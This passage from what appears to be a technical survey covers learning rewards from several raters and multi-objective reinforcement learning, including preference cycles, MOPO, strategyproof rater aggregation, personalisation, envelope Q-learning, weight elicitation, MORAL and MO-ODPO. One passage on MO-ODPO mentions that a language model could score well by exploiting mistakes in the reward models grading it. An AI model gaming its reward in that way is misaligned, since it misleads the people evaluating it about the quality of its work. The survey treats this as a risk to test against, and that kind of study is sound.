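Some disagreements don't fit any single reward. Suppose a third of raters rank three policies P > Q > R, a third rank them Q > R > P, and a third rank them R > P > Q. Then two thirds prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R, and two thirds prefer R to P. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each of these majorities requires a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69, so the three gaps add up to 2.08. But for any single reward, the gaps from P to Q, Q to R, and R back to P must add up to zero. The best-fitting pooled reward therefore scores all three policies equally and predicts 50% for every pair.

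Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use a cycle of this kind in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They split the excess loss, which is the loss above the minimum that random answers make unavoidable, into an *embedding loss* from features that fail to distinguish options and an *agreement cost* from preferences that no single reward can fit, even when the features distinguish every option. Better features reduce the embedding loss but can reveal cycles that coarser features had hidden.

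In experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, including joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total loss was often lowest with a medium number of features. Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse, but the increases in loss probably reflect limited data or imperfect training. With unlimited data and perfect training, a model could ignore features that didn't help, so adding features can't raise the lowest achievable loss. In the cycle above, for example, the best reward is flat and the total loss is the same with either coarse or fine features.

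Learning a separate reward for each rater avoids the cycle, because each rater's own ranking is consistent and adding the rewards always gives a consistent ranking. The developer then has to make the raters' scales comparable. Pooling the raters' answers does this implicitly, through how often each answer is given.

### Reaching a target with weighted sums

Max-min, the product and most other power means are harder to train on than a weighted sum, because they apply to the total outcome and don't split into a reward for each step. Xiong and Singh avoid this problem by replacing the formula with a target. They developed their method for language models with multiple objectives, such as harmlessness and humour, and several groups of users who weigh them differently.

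Each group n has its own weights α, its own exponent p and a minimum acceptable score c. Its *target set* contains every vector of average rewards whose power mean is at least c. For a group that uses max-min, for example, this means that every objective scores at least c. The developer can aim for *consensus*, which means getting as close as possible to the region where all the target sets overlap. Alternatively, the developer can minimise *malfare*, a combined measure of how far the policy is from each group's target:

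malfare = (Σ ζₙ (dₙ²)^q)^(1/q), with q ≥ 1

Here dₙ is the distance to group n's target set and ζₙ is the weight on that group. A larger q puts more emphasis on the group that is furthest from its target.

The algorithm, MOPO, repeats these steps:

1. Find the best policy for a weighted sum of the objectives, starting with equal weights.
2. Estimate that policy's average reward on each objective, and average the result with those of earlier rounds.
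3. Find the nearest point in the target region. For malfare, find the nearest point in each group's target set and combine the directions to them.
4. Use the direction from the current average towards the target as the next set of weights.

After the last round, it returns a random mixture of the policies it found.

In the original table, the two raters' utilities can serve as the objectives, with a target of at least 5 for each. Equal weights in the first round select P, which scores (12, 1). The nearest point that meets both targets is (12, 5), so the second round puts all the weight on rater 2 and selects R. The average over the two rounds is (8.5, 3), which is still too low only for rater 2, so R wins every later round. After T rounds, rater 2's average is 4/T below the target. The method uses only weighted sums, yet it selects the max-min policy in every round after the first.

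The result depends on the choice of c. If the requirement were only 4 for each rater, the average would reach (6.75, 4) after one round of P and three of R. The method would then have no shortfall to correct, even though Q offers rater 1 more, at (8, 4). Xiong and Singh show that the method maximises the power mean when c is the highest attainable value, but the developer doesn't know that value in advance.

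The target also applies to averages, so a policy can meet it even when individual outcomes are bad. For example, a chatbot that is harmless but useless on half its prompts, and helpful but harmful on the other half, could reach a balanced average without giving any balanced responses.

### How well the method works

The main theorem for consensus concerns the gap between the mixture's distance from the target and the smallest distance any policy could achieve. This gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√M + 1/√T, where M is the number of comparisons per objective and T is the number of rounds. The result requires the true rewards to be weighted sums of known features, and the comparisons to cover those features well. For malfare, the 1/√T term becomes T^(−1/(2q)), so halving it when q = 2 takes sixteen times as many rounds.

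Another version of the algorithm collects new comparisons as it runs and learns each group's weights. For each pair of responses, the group names the objective on which the two responses differ most. Under the model, people are more likely to name an objective if they give it more weight or if the responses differ more on it. Naming an objective is easier than giving numerical weights, but the learned weights still depend on the scales of the objective rewards.

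In practice, the weighted-sum step can be very cheap for language models. If π₁ to πₘ are models trained on one objective each, an existing method called MOD combines them without further training:

π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^d₁ × … × πₘ(y | x)^dₘ

It raises each model's probability for a response y to the power of that model's weight, then multiplies the results. A robot developer would usually need a new training run for each round. If a convex coverage set was already available, each round would only require looking up the best policy for the new weights.

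Xiong and Singh tested MOPO on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with rewards for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They used seven rounds and estimated average rewards from 100 prompts. With p = 0.5, MOPO got closer to the target than the three other methods at all five weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. With equal weights, its distance from the target was 0.015, compared with 0.078 for the next best method. On harmlessness and humour, MOPO was clearly better than MOD at two weightings and nearly tied with it at the other three, including one where it was slightly worse.

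These comparisons favour MOPO because they score each method by its distance from the target, and MOPO minimises that distance. MOD and a method that averages model parameters were designed for weighted sums. The third competitor trained directly on the power mean, whose formula doesn't work with negative rewards, so it replaced them with zero even though the zero point is arbitrary. Xiong and Singh suspect it did poorly because the resulting flat rewards gave it nothing to learn from.

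The results for max-min were mixed. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two scores was 0.03 for MOPO and −0.14 for a model trained directly on max-min. On harmlessness and humour, it was 1.10 for MOPO and 1.15 for the directly trained model, so MOPO did worse there by the paper's own criterion.

The experiments with two groups also give only limited evidence for MOPO. It came closer to the target in three of five cases on harmlessness and humour, and in four of five on harmlessness and helpfulness. But in the latter test, the second group only required both scores to be at least zero, which the definition of the first group's target already required. Adding the second group therefore didn't change the target, and MOPO's distances were almost identical to those with one group. In both tests, the researchers wrote the groups' requirements themselves, so the results don't show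 how well the method resolves disagreements between real people.

### Raters who exaggerate

So far the raters have answered honestly, but under these formulas they can gain by answering dishonestly. In the example, rater 2 can change the sum's choice from P to R by answering each comparison the same way every time, which raises their true utility from 1 to 5. Max-min favors raters who seem badly off. If rater 1's utilities appeared to be a tenth of their true size, at 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the rule would pick P instead of R. Multiplying all of a rater's utilities by the same number doesn't change the product's choice, but rater 1 could still get P chosen by reporting utilities of 12, 2 and 1.

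A learning method is *strategyproof* if no rater can expect to gain by answering according to a false reward, whatever the other raters do. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that neither the max-min method of Chakraborty and colleagues nor an existing method based on the sum of utilities is strategyproof.

Their example of summing the raters' rewards has two options, with features (½, ½) and (¾, 0). Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second. Maximizing the sum selects the balanced option, which gives each of them ½. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the balanced option appears worth nothing to them. Maximizing the sum then selects the other option, and rater 1 gets ¾. Scaling every rater's weights to the same length wouldn't prevent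 this, because the lie changes the direction of the weights and not just their size.

One dishonest rater can do far more damage in the worst case. Suppose most raters like option a, which is worth nothing to rater 1, while option b is worth a tiny amount to rater 1 and nothing to anyone else. If b also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about, rater 1 can falsely report a strong preference for that feature and get b chosen. The group then loses almost all its utility for rater 1's tiny gain. In the proof, however, each honest rater has only a mild preference, and rater 1 reports the strongest preference the method allows. Equal scaling would block this particular attack when there are more than two raters.

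### The price of honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total utility, or 1% with 100 raters. They prove this by recasting reward learning as an election and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The theorem implies that a strategyproof voting rule without randomness must either let one voter decide the outcome or have at most two possible outcomes.

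A dictator's favourite could be worthless to everyone else, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite and almost as good for the dictator. With k raters, the second choice would then be worth nearly k times as much in total. A rule limited to two options does badly when both are poor. Choosing the dictator or the pair of options at random doesn't raise the limit. The theorem covers the worst case, so a strategyproof method may lose much less when raters' interests overlap.

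Kleine Buening and colleagues then propose a method based on medians for a restricted case, in which each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, then take the median weight across raters for each feature. If the weights are −1, 2 and 3, the median is 2, and the rater at 3 can't raise it by claiming 100. To allow for estimation error, they consider a range of plausible weights for each rater and choose the policy with the best worst-case result.

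The gain from lying is then at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers per rater. It also depends on how well the clips in a rater's questions cover what the policy might do. Collecting more answers from each rater reduces the incentive to lie because it leaves less uncertainty to exploit.

The guarantee requires that a policy can set every feature independently, so that it can reach the maximum on all of them at once. This excludes the trade-off between speed and safety, where a policy must give up some of one to get more of the other. Raters may still disagree about whether more of a feature is good or bad.

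When trade-offs exist, a rater can again gain by lying. Suppose three raters choose among the original routes A, B and C, and their weights on speed and safety are (2, 1.1), (1, 1.2) and (0.2, 0.6). The median weights are (1, 1.1), so C wins with 12.6 points against 10 for A. If the first rater claims to give safety no weight, the medians become (1, 0.6) and A wins with 10 points against 9.6 for C. The first rater's true utility rises from 18.6 to 20.

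Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that the method approaches the best total utility as the number of raters and answers grows. Their proof assumes that the median of many raters approaches their average, which isn't true in general. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 1 and 40% give it −5, the average is −1.4 and the median is 1, however many raters take part. The method would then maximise a feature that does the group more harm than good. Medians limit the influence of people who truly feel strongly as well as those who exaggerate.

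Other researchers have proposed paying raters in a way that makes honesty worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments impractical in many applications.

### The case against combining at all

Gârbacea argues that developers of language models should usually avoid having to combine people's preferences by letting the model behave differently for different people. A chatbot trained on averaged preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, the chatbot will be direct with everyone. Personal settings could serve the minority better without making the majority worse off.

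If each rater could have their own robot, rater 1 would choose P from the original table and get 12, while rater 2 would choose R and get 5. No shared policy gives both raters these rewards. Even with Q, the compromise, rater 1 would get four points less and rater 2 would get one point less.

The evidence for language models is less clear. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, but LaMP is a benchmark designed to test personalisation. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal rewards predicted people's answers in real chatbot comparisons no better than a shared reward did.

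Gârbacea also considers the objection that shared systems need shared standards. A chatbot that behaves differently for each user is harder to audit and regulate, and users have more difficulty knowing whether they are being treated fairly. Gârbacea responds with *bounded personalisation*, in which users can choose the tone, length and level of detail, while factual accuracy, safety and protection of other people stay the same for everyone. Value-laden topics fall in between, and personalising them requires transparency and user control.

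Whether each user can have a separate policy depends on who bears the consequences. Separate policies work well for the length of a chatbot's answers, but there is little room for choice in how a delivery robot trades speed against safety. A faster robot gets the parcel to a hurried customer sooner, but more of the risk falls on pedestrians who never ordered anything. Letting each customer choose a setting would not protect those pedestrians, because all the robots would use the same pavement.

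Someone also has to decide where the boundary lies. Gârbacea proposes deciding this through open deliberation and procedures that people can contest. Both lead to a collective decision, so people who disagree about the limits still need a rule for combining their views. For example, a city could let customers choose the delivery time, but it would need a single speed limit for robots near pedestrians.

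## How are the trade-off policies found, and how does a person choose among them?

When each customer can have a separate setting, the developer needs a set of policies that covers the possible trade-offs and a way to match customers to policies. The simplest way to build the set is to do a separate training run for each policy weight. The main advantage of this method, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes, is that the developer can use any of the many algorithms for a single reward.

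The number of runs rises quickly with the number of reward components. If the weights go up in steps of 0.1, there are 11 combinations for two components, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Many runs also find the same policy as another run. For the delivery robot, 11 runs find only three different routes.

A developer can save runs by testing the two extreme weights and then only the weights at which known policies tie. Runs at speed weights of 0 and 1 find B and A. These two tie at 0.5, and a run there finds C. C ties with B at 0.4 and with A at 0.6, and runs at those weights find nothing better. The search can stop after these five runs because the best possible score is a convex function of the weight, which rules out a better policy at the weights in between. This approach, called *linear support*, works only if each run finds the true optimum, which deep reinforcement learning can't guarantee.

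### One policy for every weight

The developer can instead train a single network that takes the weight as an input. Pb-MORL does this with *envelope Q-learning*, an algorithm from *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019).

Ordinary Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) towards

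r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. With a vector reward, Q(s, a, w) is a vector of expected returns, and it depends on w because the agent behaves differently under different weights. The obvious update uses the next action with the highest w · Q(s′, a′, w). Envelope Q-learning searches over weights as well as actions:

Q(s, a, w) ← r + γ Q(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* maximise w · Q(s′, a′, w′)

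The weight w still determines the score. The search over w′ lets the algorithm use anything it has learned while training under other weights.

Suppose the robot is at a junction and training with weights of 0.55 on speed and 0.45 on safety. Its estimates for these weights are still poor: (7, 0) for turning right, which scores 3.85, and (3, 3) for turning left, which scores 3. Under equal weights, however, it has already learned that turning left leads to route C, worth (6, 6). An update that considered only the estimates for the current weights would use the right turn. The envelope update also considers the estimates for other weights, so it uses (6, 6), which scores 6 under the current weights. What the robot learns under one set of weights therefore helps it immediately under others.

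The algorithm is named after the upper envelope on a graph of score against weight. Each known vector is a straight line on this graph, and the update follows the envelope, which is the highest line at each weight.

*Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models* (2020) gives the convergence guarantee. Applying the update everywhere multiplies the distance between any two sets of estimates by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, 69 rounds are enough to halve the error. But the distance compares only weighted totals, so the guarantee doesn't cover each component. At a speed weight of 0.6, for example, (10, 0) and (6, 6) have the same total and count as identical. The guarantee is also proved for an algorithm that has access to the environment's transition probabilities, whereas Pb-MORL learns from samples.

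*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) compared a single weight-conditioned policy with policies that were each trained for one weighting, using a standard policy-gradient algorithm instead of the envelope update. A simulated robot searched houses for an object, with five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, seeing many objects, and staying safe. When exploration had four times the weight of each other objective, the shared policy found the object in 68% of test episodes, compared with 20% for the policy trained only for that weighting. When time had priority, the shared policy and the one trained for that weighting both succeeded in 56% of episodes.

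That doesn't make the shared policy a better optimiser, because finding the object was not one of the five objectives, and the specialist covered far more of the house, as its reward encouraged. Training under many weights apparently kept the shared policy closer to the basic task.

### A population whose weights move

MORL/D, the algorithm that trains LEMUR's population of policies, can adjust each policy's weights on the reward components during training using *Pareto simulated annealing*. After each evaluation, this method compares every policy with the nearest one that no other policy dominates. It raises a policy's weights on the components where that policy is ahead and lowers them where it is behind.

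Suppose two policies have equal weights on speed and safety and currently earn (7, 5) and (6, 6). The first is ahead on speed, so the method might multiply its speed weight by 1.1, divide its safety weight by 1.1, and rescale the two to add up to 1. Its weights become about (0.55, 0.45). The second is ahead on safety, so its weights become about (0.45, 0.55). The policies then move apart and fill gaps in the front. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Multi-Echelon Supply Chain Optimisation* (2025), which applies MORL/D to supply chains, lists not having to choose the weights by hand as an advantage, although fixed weights did equally well in LEMUR's one test.

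A population gives people a short list of policies to inspect, while a weight-conditioned network accepts any weights. But performance doesn't change linearly with the weights, as Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*. For the delivery robot, raising the speed weight from 0.1 to 0.35 changes nothing, and raising it from 0.39 to 0.41 switches the route from B to C.

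### What weighted sums miss

All three approaches usually train on weighted sums, so they can miss a balanced policy, as in the example of the mine with a mixed site. If roadworks close route C, route D, which scores (4, 4), is the only balanced route left. Neither A nor B dominates D, but no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum, so training on weighted sums misses it too.

As before, tossing a coin between A and B for each delivery averages (5, 5), which is better than D. But suppose a customer is only as satisfied as the lower of the two scores. If we apply this rule to the averages, the coin toss is worth 5 and D is worth 4. If we apply it to each delivery, the coin toss is worth 0, because every delivery is either very slow or very dangerous. D is still worth 4.

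For people whose utility is a weighted sum, the two calculations agree and none of them wants D. For everyone else, mixing is acceptable when results add up over many runs and the same people get the good and bad ones. A firm that cares about total delivery time and total minor damage over a month can reasonably mix A and B. Mixing is much harder to defend if one dangerous run could cause an injury that later careful runs can't undo, or if one person gets the fast delivery and another bears the risk.

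When mixing is unacceptable, a non-linear rule can select D. *Chebyshev scalarisation* measures how far each route falls short of an ideal point and picks the one whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With the ideal at (10, 10), the shortfalls are (0, 10) for A, (10, 0) for B and (6, 6) for D. With equal weights, the largest weighted shortfalls are 5, 5 and 3, so the rule picks D, as it does for any speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625.

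Training a policy on such a rule is harder when the rule applies to each run, because the best next action can depend on the reward received so far. Suppose a customer wants at least 4 on both objectives. Halfway through a delivery, a robot that has earned (4, 1) should be careful, while one that has earned (1, 4) should hurry, even if both are at the same corner. The policy therefore also needs the reward so far as an input. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* mentions Expected Utility Policy Gradient, an algorithm that balances past and future returns in this way. A rule with a threshold or an ideal point also requires a meaningful zero for each component, which comparisons don't provide.

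### How reward errors spread along the front

An error in a learned reward affects some trade-offs more than others. Suppose all four routes are open again, and the reward model scores A, B and C correctly but overrates D's safety, giving D a score of (4, 9) instead of (4, 4).

| Weight on speed | Route chosen | Truly best route | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B | B | 0 |
| 0.3 | D | B | 3 |
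| 0.5 | D | C | 2 |
| 0.7 | A | A | 0 |
| 0.9 | A | A | 0 |

This one wrong number puts D in first place at every speed weight between 0.2 and 0.6, and C drops out of the set. The error inflates D's score most when safety has nearly all the weight, but it doesn't change the winner there because B is still ahead.

More generally, if every policy's estimated weighted return is within ε of its true value, the chosen policy is at most 2ε worse than the best one, since the estimate may be ε too high for the chosen policy and ε too low for the best. Suppose speed returns can be wrong by 0.5 and safety returns by 3. The chosen policy could then be up to 1.5 worse than the best at a speed weight of 0.9, and up to 5.5 worse at a speed weight of 0.1. The limit on the loss is therefore higher for cautious customers, because their policies depend more on the less reliable safety returns.

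Training can spread errors further. The envelope update uses the highest-scoring estimate from any weight, so an overestimate at one weight can raise the estimates at others. When policies in a population share experience, they all learn from the same mistaken rewards.

Adikari and colleagues measured how well LEMUR's learned rewards ranked whole trajectories, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true rewards. The learned rewards scored 0.90 on the cheetah, 0.86 on the hopper and only 0.35 on the drawer task. Each score covers a whole environment, so a developer can't tell from it whether errors are concentrated at one end of the front. With scripted raters, the developer could find out by training an oracle at each weight and plotting how far the learned policy falls short of it.

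### Finding one person's weights by comparing policies

A customer choosing among three routes can look at all of them. If there are hundreds of policies, or one policy that accepts any weights, it is easier to work out the customer's weights first. The objectives' rewards are already known or estimated, so only those few weights remain to be learned.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, do this by asking the person to compare policies. They assume that the person's utility is a weighted sum of k known objectives, and that the person answers "indistinguishable" when two policies differ by at most a small amount ε. Their method has four steps:

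1. Find the best policy for each objective alone, and ask the person to compare these until one is left as a benchmark.
2. Without asking anything, find other policies whose values differ from the benchmark's in as many independent directions as possible.
3. For each of these policies, find out what fraction of the benchmark's utility it is worth.
4. Solve the resulting linear equations for the weights, and compute the best policy under them.

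The third step needs a trick, because a comparison shows which policy is better but not by how much. Shao and colleagues add a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on every objective, and use it to dilute the benchmark. Rater 1 prefers A to B, so A is the benchmark. The system then asks whether rater 1 would rather have B for certain or a 50% chance of A and otherwise no delivery. The gamble is worth 4 and B is worth 2, so rater 1 takes the gamble. At a 25% chance of A, both are worth 2 and rater 1 can't choose. B is therefore worth a quarter as much as A:

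10 × (weight on safety) = 0.25 × 10 × (weight on speed)

The weights must add up to 1, so they are 0.8 and 0.2. Three questions have recovered rater 1's profile.

In general, the method needs a number of comparisons proportional to k log(k/ε), where k is the number of objectives, so the number of comparisons grows only slightly faster than k. The same sets of policies can also serve many users. There are at most k possible benchmarks, so the system needs to prepare at most k sets of policies, even for thousands of users, and only has to repeat the questions for each user.

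The bound on the quality of the final policy is much weaker. The loss is at most proportional to

(√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) × ε^(1/3)

where d is the number of independent directions in the policies' values. With two objectives and two directions, the first factor is already about 360. A second version of the method replaces that factor with k^(13/6), or about 4.5, but requires a cut-off that depends on ε. The system can estimate ε by asking the person to compare the benchmark with a slightly diluted copy of itself. In both versions ε has to fall to an eighth of its size to halve the bound, and Shao and colleagues leave open whether this can be improved.

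People also can't compare policies written as long tables of states and actions. Shao and colleagues therefore represent each policy by at most k + 1 trajectories whose weighted average return exactly equals the policy's value. With two objectives, such as speed and safety, three trajectories are enough. The algorithm finds them efficiently by extending a small set of trajectories one step at a time and, after each step, discarding those it doesn't need to preserve the average. A random sample of trajectories would be simpler, but it could easily miss a rare crash, which might be the only thing a cautious person cares about.

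Their own example shows how the weighted-sum assumption can fail. Driving to the airport takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours if there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, so the model predicts that anyone who cares only about time will drive. But someone with a plane to catch would probably take the subway to avoid the risk of a three-hour drive.

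A dislike of gambles also distorts raters' answers to the questions about diluted policies. If rater 1 required a 40% chance of A before giving up a guaranteed B, the equations would put the speed weight at 0.71 instead of 0.8. The robot would still take route A, but for a rater who required more than a 67% chance, it would take route C. Someone waiting for medicine may also value a missed delivery at much less than zero.

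### Comparing groups of clips

A single clip can mislead people about a policy, because a policy that alternates between good and bad runs will sometimes look excellent. Hwang and colleagues reduce this problem by asking people to compare two small groups of trajectories, each group generated with a different set of weights. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the method then picks the most probable of those that remain.

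They tested this on the house-search robot in scenarios such as looking for something quietly at midnight while a child sleeps. For each scenario, they used cosine similarity to compare the inferred weights with weights that experts chose. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two sets of weights are in the same proportions.

| What the person provided | Similarity to expert weights |
|---|---|
| 50 comparisons of single trajectories | 0.358 |
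| 500 comparisons of single trajectories | 0.897 |
| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.935 |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.862 |
| One demonstration | 0.707 |
| One written instruction, interpreted by ChatGPT | 0.614 |

The first, third and fourth rows can be compared fairly because each required people to watch 100 trajectories, and groups did far better. But part of the gap is due to how badly the single comparisons did. Giving all five objectives equal weight, without asking anyone anything, always scores at least 0.447, so fifty single comparisons were worse than no information. The weights inferred from them were also extremely uneven, which suggests that the fitting procedure put nearly all the weight on one objective, often the wrong one. Starting from roughly equal weights and changing them only as the answers required might have fixed much of this.

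Hwang and colleagues then showed people a scenario and two trajectories, one made for that scenario and one for another, and asked which one suited the scenario better. People chose correctly 65% of the time when the weights came from groups of two, and 55% when they came from single comparisons. The paper reports this as a 17.8% improvement, which is the relative difference. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best method often produced behaviour that people couldn't match to its scenario. The written-instruction method, which used the 2023 version of ChatGPT, reached 60% with far less effort from the user.

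### Learning from demonstrations, then asking about weights

The methods of Shao and Hwang and their colleagues take the objectives' rewards as given. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022), one of the systems that Adikari and colleagues compared with LEMUR, first learns rewards from demonstrations by several experts. For each expert, an agent learns to imitate the expert while a network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The system extracts a reward from this network, so every expert contributes one component to the vector reward. A developer can add a hand-written reward for the main task.

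The second stage looks for weights on these components. The system starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and trains an agent using the average weights. It then asks a person which of two of the agent's trajectories they prefer, updates the distribution using the Bradley-Terry model, and trains again with the new average. This repeats until the system reaches its limit on questions.

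Suppose the components are speed and safety, and every speed weight p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first. A scores 10p and B scores 10(1 − p), so if the person prefers A to B, the system multiplies the probability of each p by σ(20p − 10). This raises the average speed weight from 0.5 to 0.74. MORAL next looks for a pair that will be informative whichever way the person answers. Comparing C with B would add little information, because C scores higher under almost all the weights that are still likely. Comparing A with C is better, because C still scores higher than A under a good share of those weights.

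In one experiment, an agent in a small grid world had 75 steps to rescue six lost people and fight a fire. MORAL had a hand-written reward for fighting the fire and learned about rescue from 50 artificial demonstrations. After 25 questions, it saved 5.8 people on average and scored 40 on the fire. The single-reward method of Christiano and colleagues saved 5.6 people and scored 12 on the fire after 1,000 questions. The demonstrations and the fire reward gave MORAL a large head start, so it isn't fair to compare the methods by the number of questions alone.

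In a second grid world, the agent delivered parcels and could also help people, clean up dirt and avoid breaking vases. One scripted expert demonstrated helping and the other cleaning, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues ran MORAL with many different priorities, and 25 questions were usually enough to produce a policy that matched them. When the questions used randomly chosen pairs, the policies were less accurate after 50 questions than after 25. Random answers to one question in ten sharply reduced accuracy.

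They also tried a scripted person who preferred trajectories with more broken vases. When the agent used only the two experts' rewards, it still broke fewer vases as training went on. The weights on the experts can't be negative, so no answers could make the combined reward favor something both experts disliked. LEMUR's range has the same limit. This is a disadvantage for the courier firm with unusual priorities, but it protects against someone who wants the agent to do damage. The protection covers only what all the components agree on. When Peschl and colleagues included the hand-written delivery reward, which didn't depend on vases, policies with more weight on deliveries broke more vases.

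MORAL learns rewards from several people, but one person answers all the questions about weights and so decides how much each expert counts. It also produces a single policy, so a customer with different priorities needs another training run. The learned rewards may not be reliable enough for retraining, because Peschl and colleagues found that training a new agent on them reduced performance. This suggests that the rewards were accurate mainly for behaviour like that of the agent they were learned with.

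### Language models that take weights in the prompt

Training a separate language model for every customer would be far too expensive, so developers have looked for ways to adjust one or a few models. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, describe two main approaches. The first is *parameter merging*, which Rewarded Soups and Personalized Soups introduced in 2023. The developer trains one specialist model per objective and averages their parameters using the user's weights:

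θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

The developer can handle a change in a user's weights without more training, but must store a specialist for each objective and merge the specialists again whenever a query comes with new weights.

The second approach trains one model that takes the weights as part of its prompt. Directional preference alignment, from 2024, is an early example. It represents the user's trade-off as a direction in the space of rewards, has the model write several responses, and trains it to imitate those that score best in that direction. These models take little compute to run, but Gupta and colleagues report that they had been harder to steer and had performed worse than merged models.

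MO-ODPO combines weights in the prompt with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. For each prompt, the system draws random weights for the objectives, writes them in front of the prompt, and has the current model produce two responses. A separate reward model for each objective scores both responses. DPO then treats the response with the higher weighted sum of scores as the better one.

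Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the first wins by 0.78 to 0.64. If the weights are the other way round, the second wins by 0.76 to 0.42. The model then trains on the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses, π(y) is the model's probability of writing y given the prompt and weights, π₀ is the model before this training, and β controls how far the model may move from π₀. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with β log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. Lowering the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

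Gupta and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on summarising Reddit posts. For the summaries, one reward model favoured complete ones and the other favoured factual ones, which tended to be short. They evaluated 11 settings of the weights, from one extreme to the other. MO-ODPO's front dominated those of three of the four competitors. The fourth, a merged model whose specialists had also used DPO, scored higher at the extremes but worse in between. The abstract's claim that MO-ODPO Pareto-dominates existing baselines is therefore a little too strong.

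The reward models that graded these tests had also supplied the training signal, so a model could have scored well by exploiting their mistakes. Gupta and colleagues therefore had a separate language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, compare 1,000 responses. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than its competitors'. Its smallest lead was over an existing method that also put weights in the prompt but used ordinary reinforcement learning.

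The results depended on how often each weight appeared in training. On Anthropic's data, when the system drew mostly extreme weights, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On the summaries, drawing mostly balanced weights made the model respond in much the same way at every setting. A developer therefore has to tune this distribution for each task. Gupta and colleagues also warn that weights in the prompt can guide the outcome but not guarantee it.

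In these tests, merging parameters produced a wide range of usable trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the two objectives conflicted. This complicates a common view, suggested by Kong and colleagues, that merging might work when objectives go together but not when they compete. LEMUR's failed attempt to average two robot controllers does fit that view. Merging probably worked here because both specialists started from the same trained language model and stayed close enough to it.

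Kong and colleagues propose combining the specialists' hidden states, the signals inside the networks, instead of their parameters. They argue that combining only the final word probabilities, as MOD does, loses context and makes the text less fluent. In their preliminary work, combining hidden states beat both alternatives but performed worse than training models directly on a weighted reward.

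## How can one tell whether such a system works?

A developer has to test whether the learned rewards predict the raters' answers, whether the policies cover the possible trade-offs, and whether each rater gets behaviour they like. Success on one test doesn't guarantee success on the others. A reward can predict every answer and still be hard for an agent to learn from. If a city deploys a single policy from a set that covers the trade-offs well, that policy may still serve half the residents badly.

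### Predicting answers the reward model hasn't seen

The usual test of a reward model is to hold back some comparisons, train on the rest, and count how often the rater chose the option with the higher learned reward. Barreto and colleagues distinguish two versions of this test. In *intra-user generalisation*, the held-out answers come from people who also supplied training answers. In *inter-user generalisation*, they come from new people, and the model may first adapt to each person using a few of their answers.

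Tests on familiar raters are easy to confuse with tests on new raters when comparing published results. Variational preference learning (VPL), a 2024 method that infers a hidden description of each rater, had been tested only on familiar raters. On that test, the reward features of Barreto and colleagues were right 61.6% of the time and VPL 61.5%. These results don't show which method would work better for a new rater.

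Average accuracy can also be high when the model predicts one group's answers badly. Suppose 90% of the answers about routes A, B and C come from people like rater 1 and 10% from people like rater 2, and nobody makes mistakes. A reward that ranks the routes in the order A, C, B predicts all of the majority's answers and none of the minority's, so its average accuracy is 90%. A reward that predicted 85% of each person's answers would have a lower average.

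Developers should report accuracy for each rater, but small samples make these figures unreliable. If 1,000 raters each supply 20 test answers, and the model's true accuracy is 70% for all of them, its measured accuracy will be 40% or less for about five raters by chance. Developers should therefore compare the spread across raters with the spread expected from chance alone, or combine the answers of similar raters.

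Accuracy is also limited because people don't always repeat their own choices. In the small chatbot-memory study mentioned earlier, participants chose the same response twice in 68% of cases. If the two answers were independent attempts to express the same preference, even a perfect reward could predict only 68–80% of choices. The limit would be 80% if every question were equally hard, and 68% if people were certain about some questions and answered the rest at random. An accuracy of 67% could be close to the limit or well below it, and a developer can't tell which without repeating some questions.

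### Measuring how well the policies cover the trade-offs

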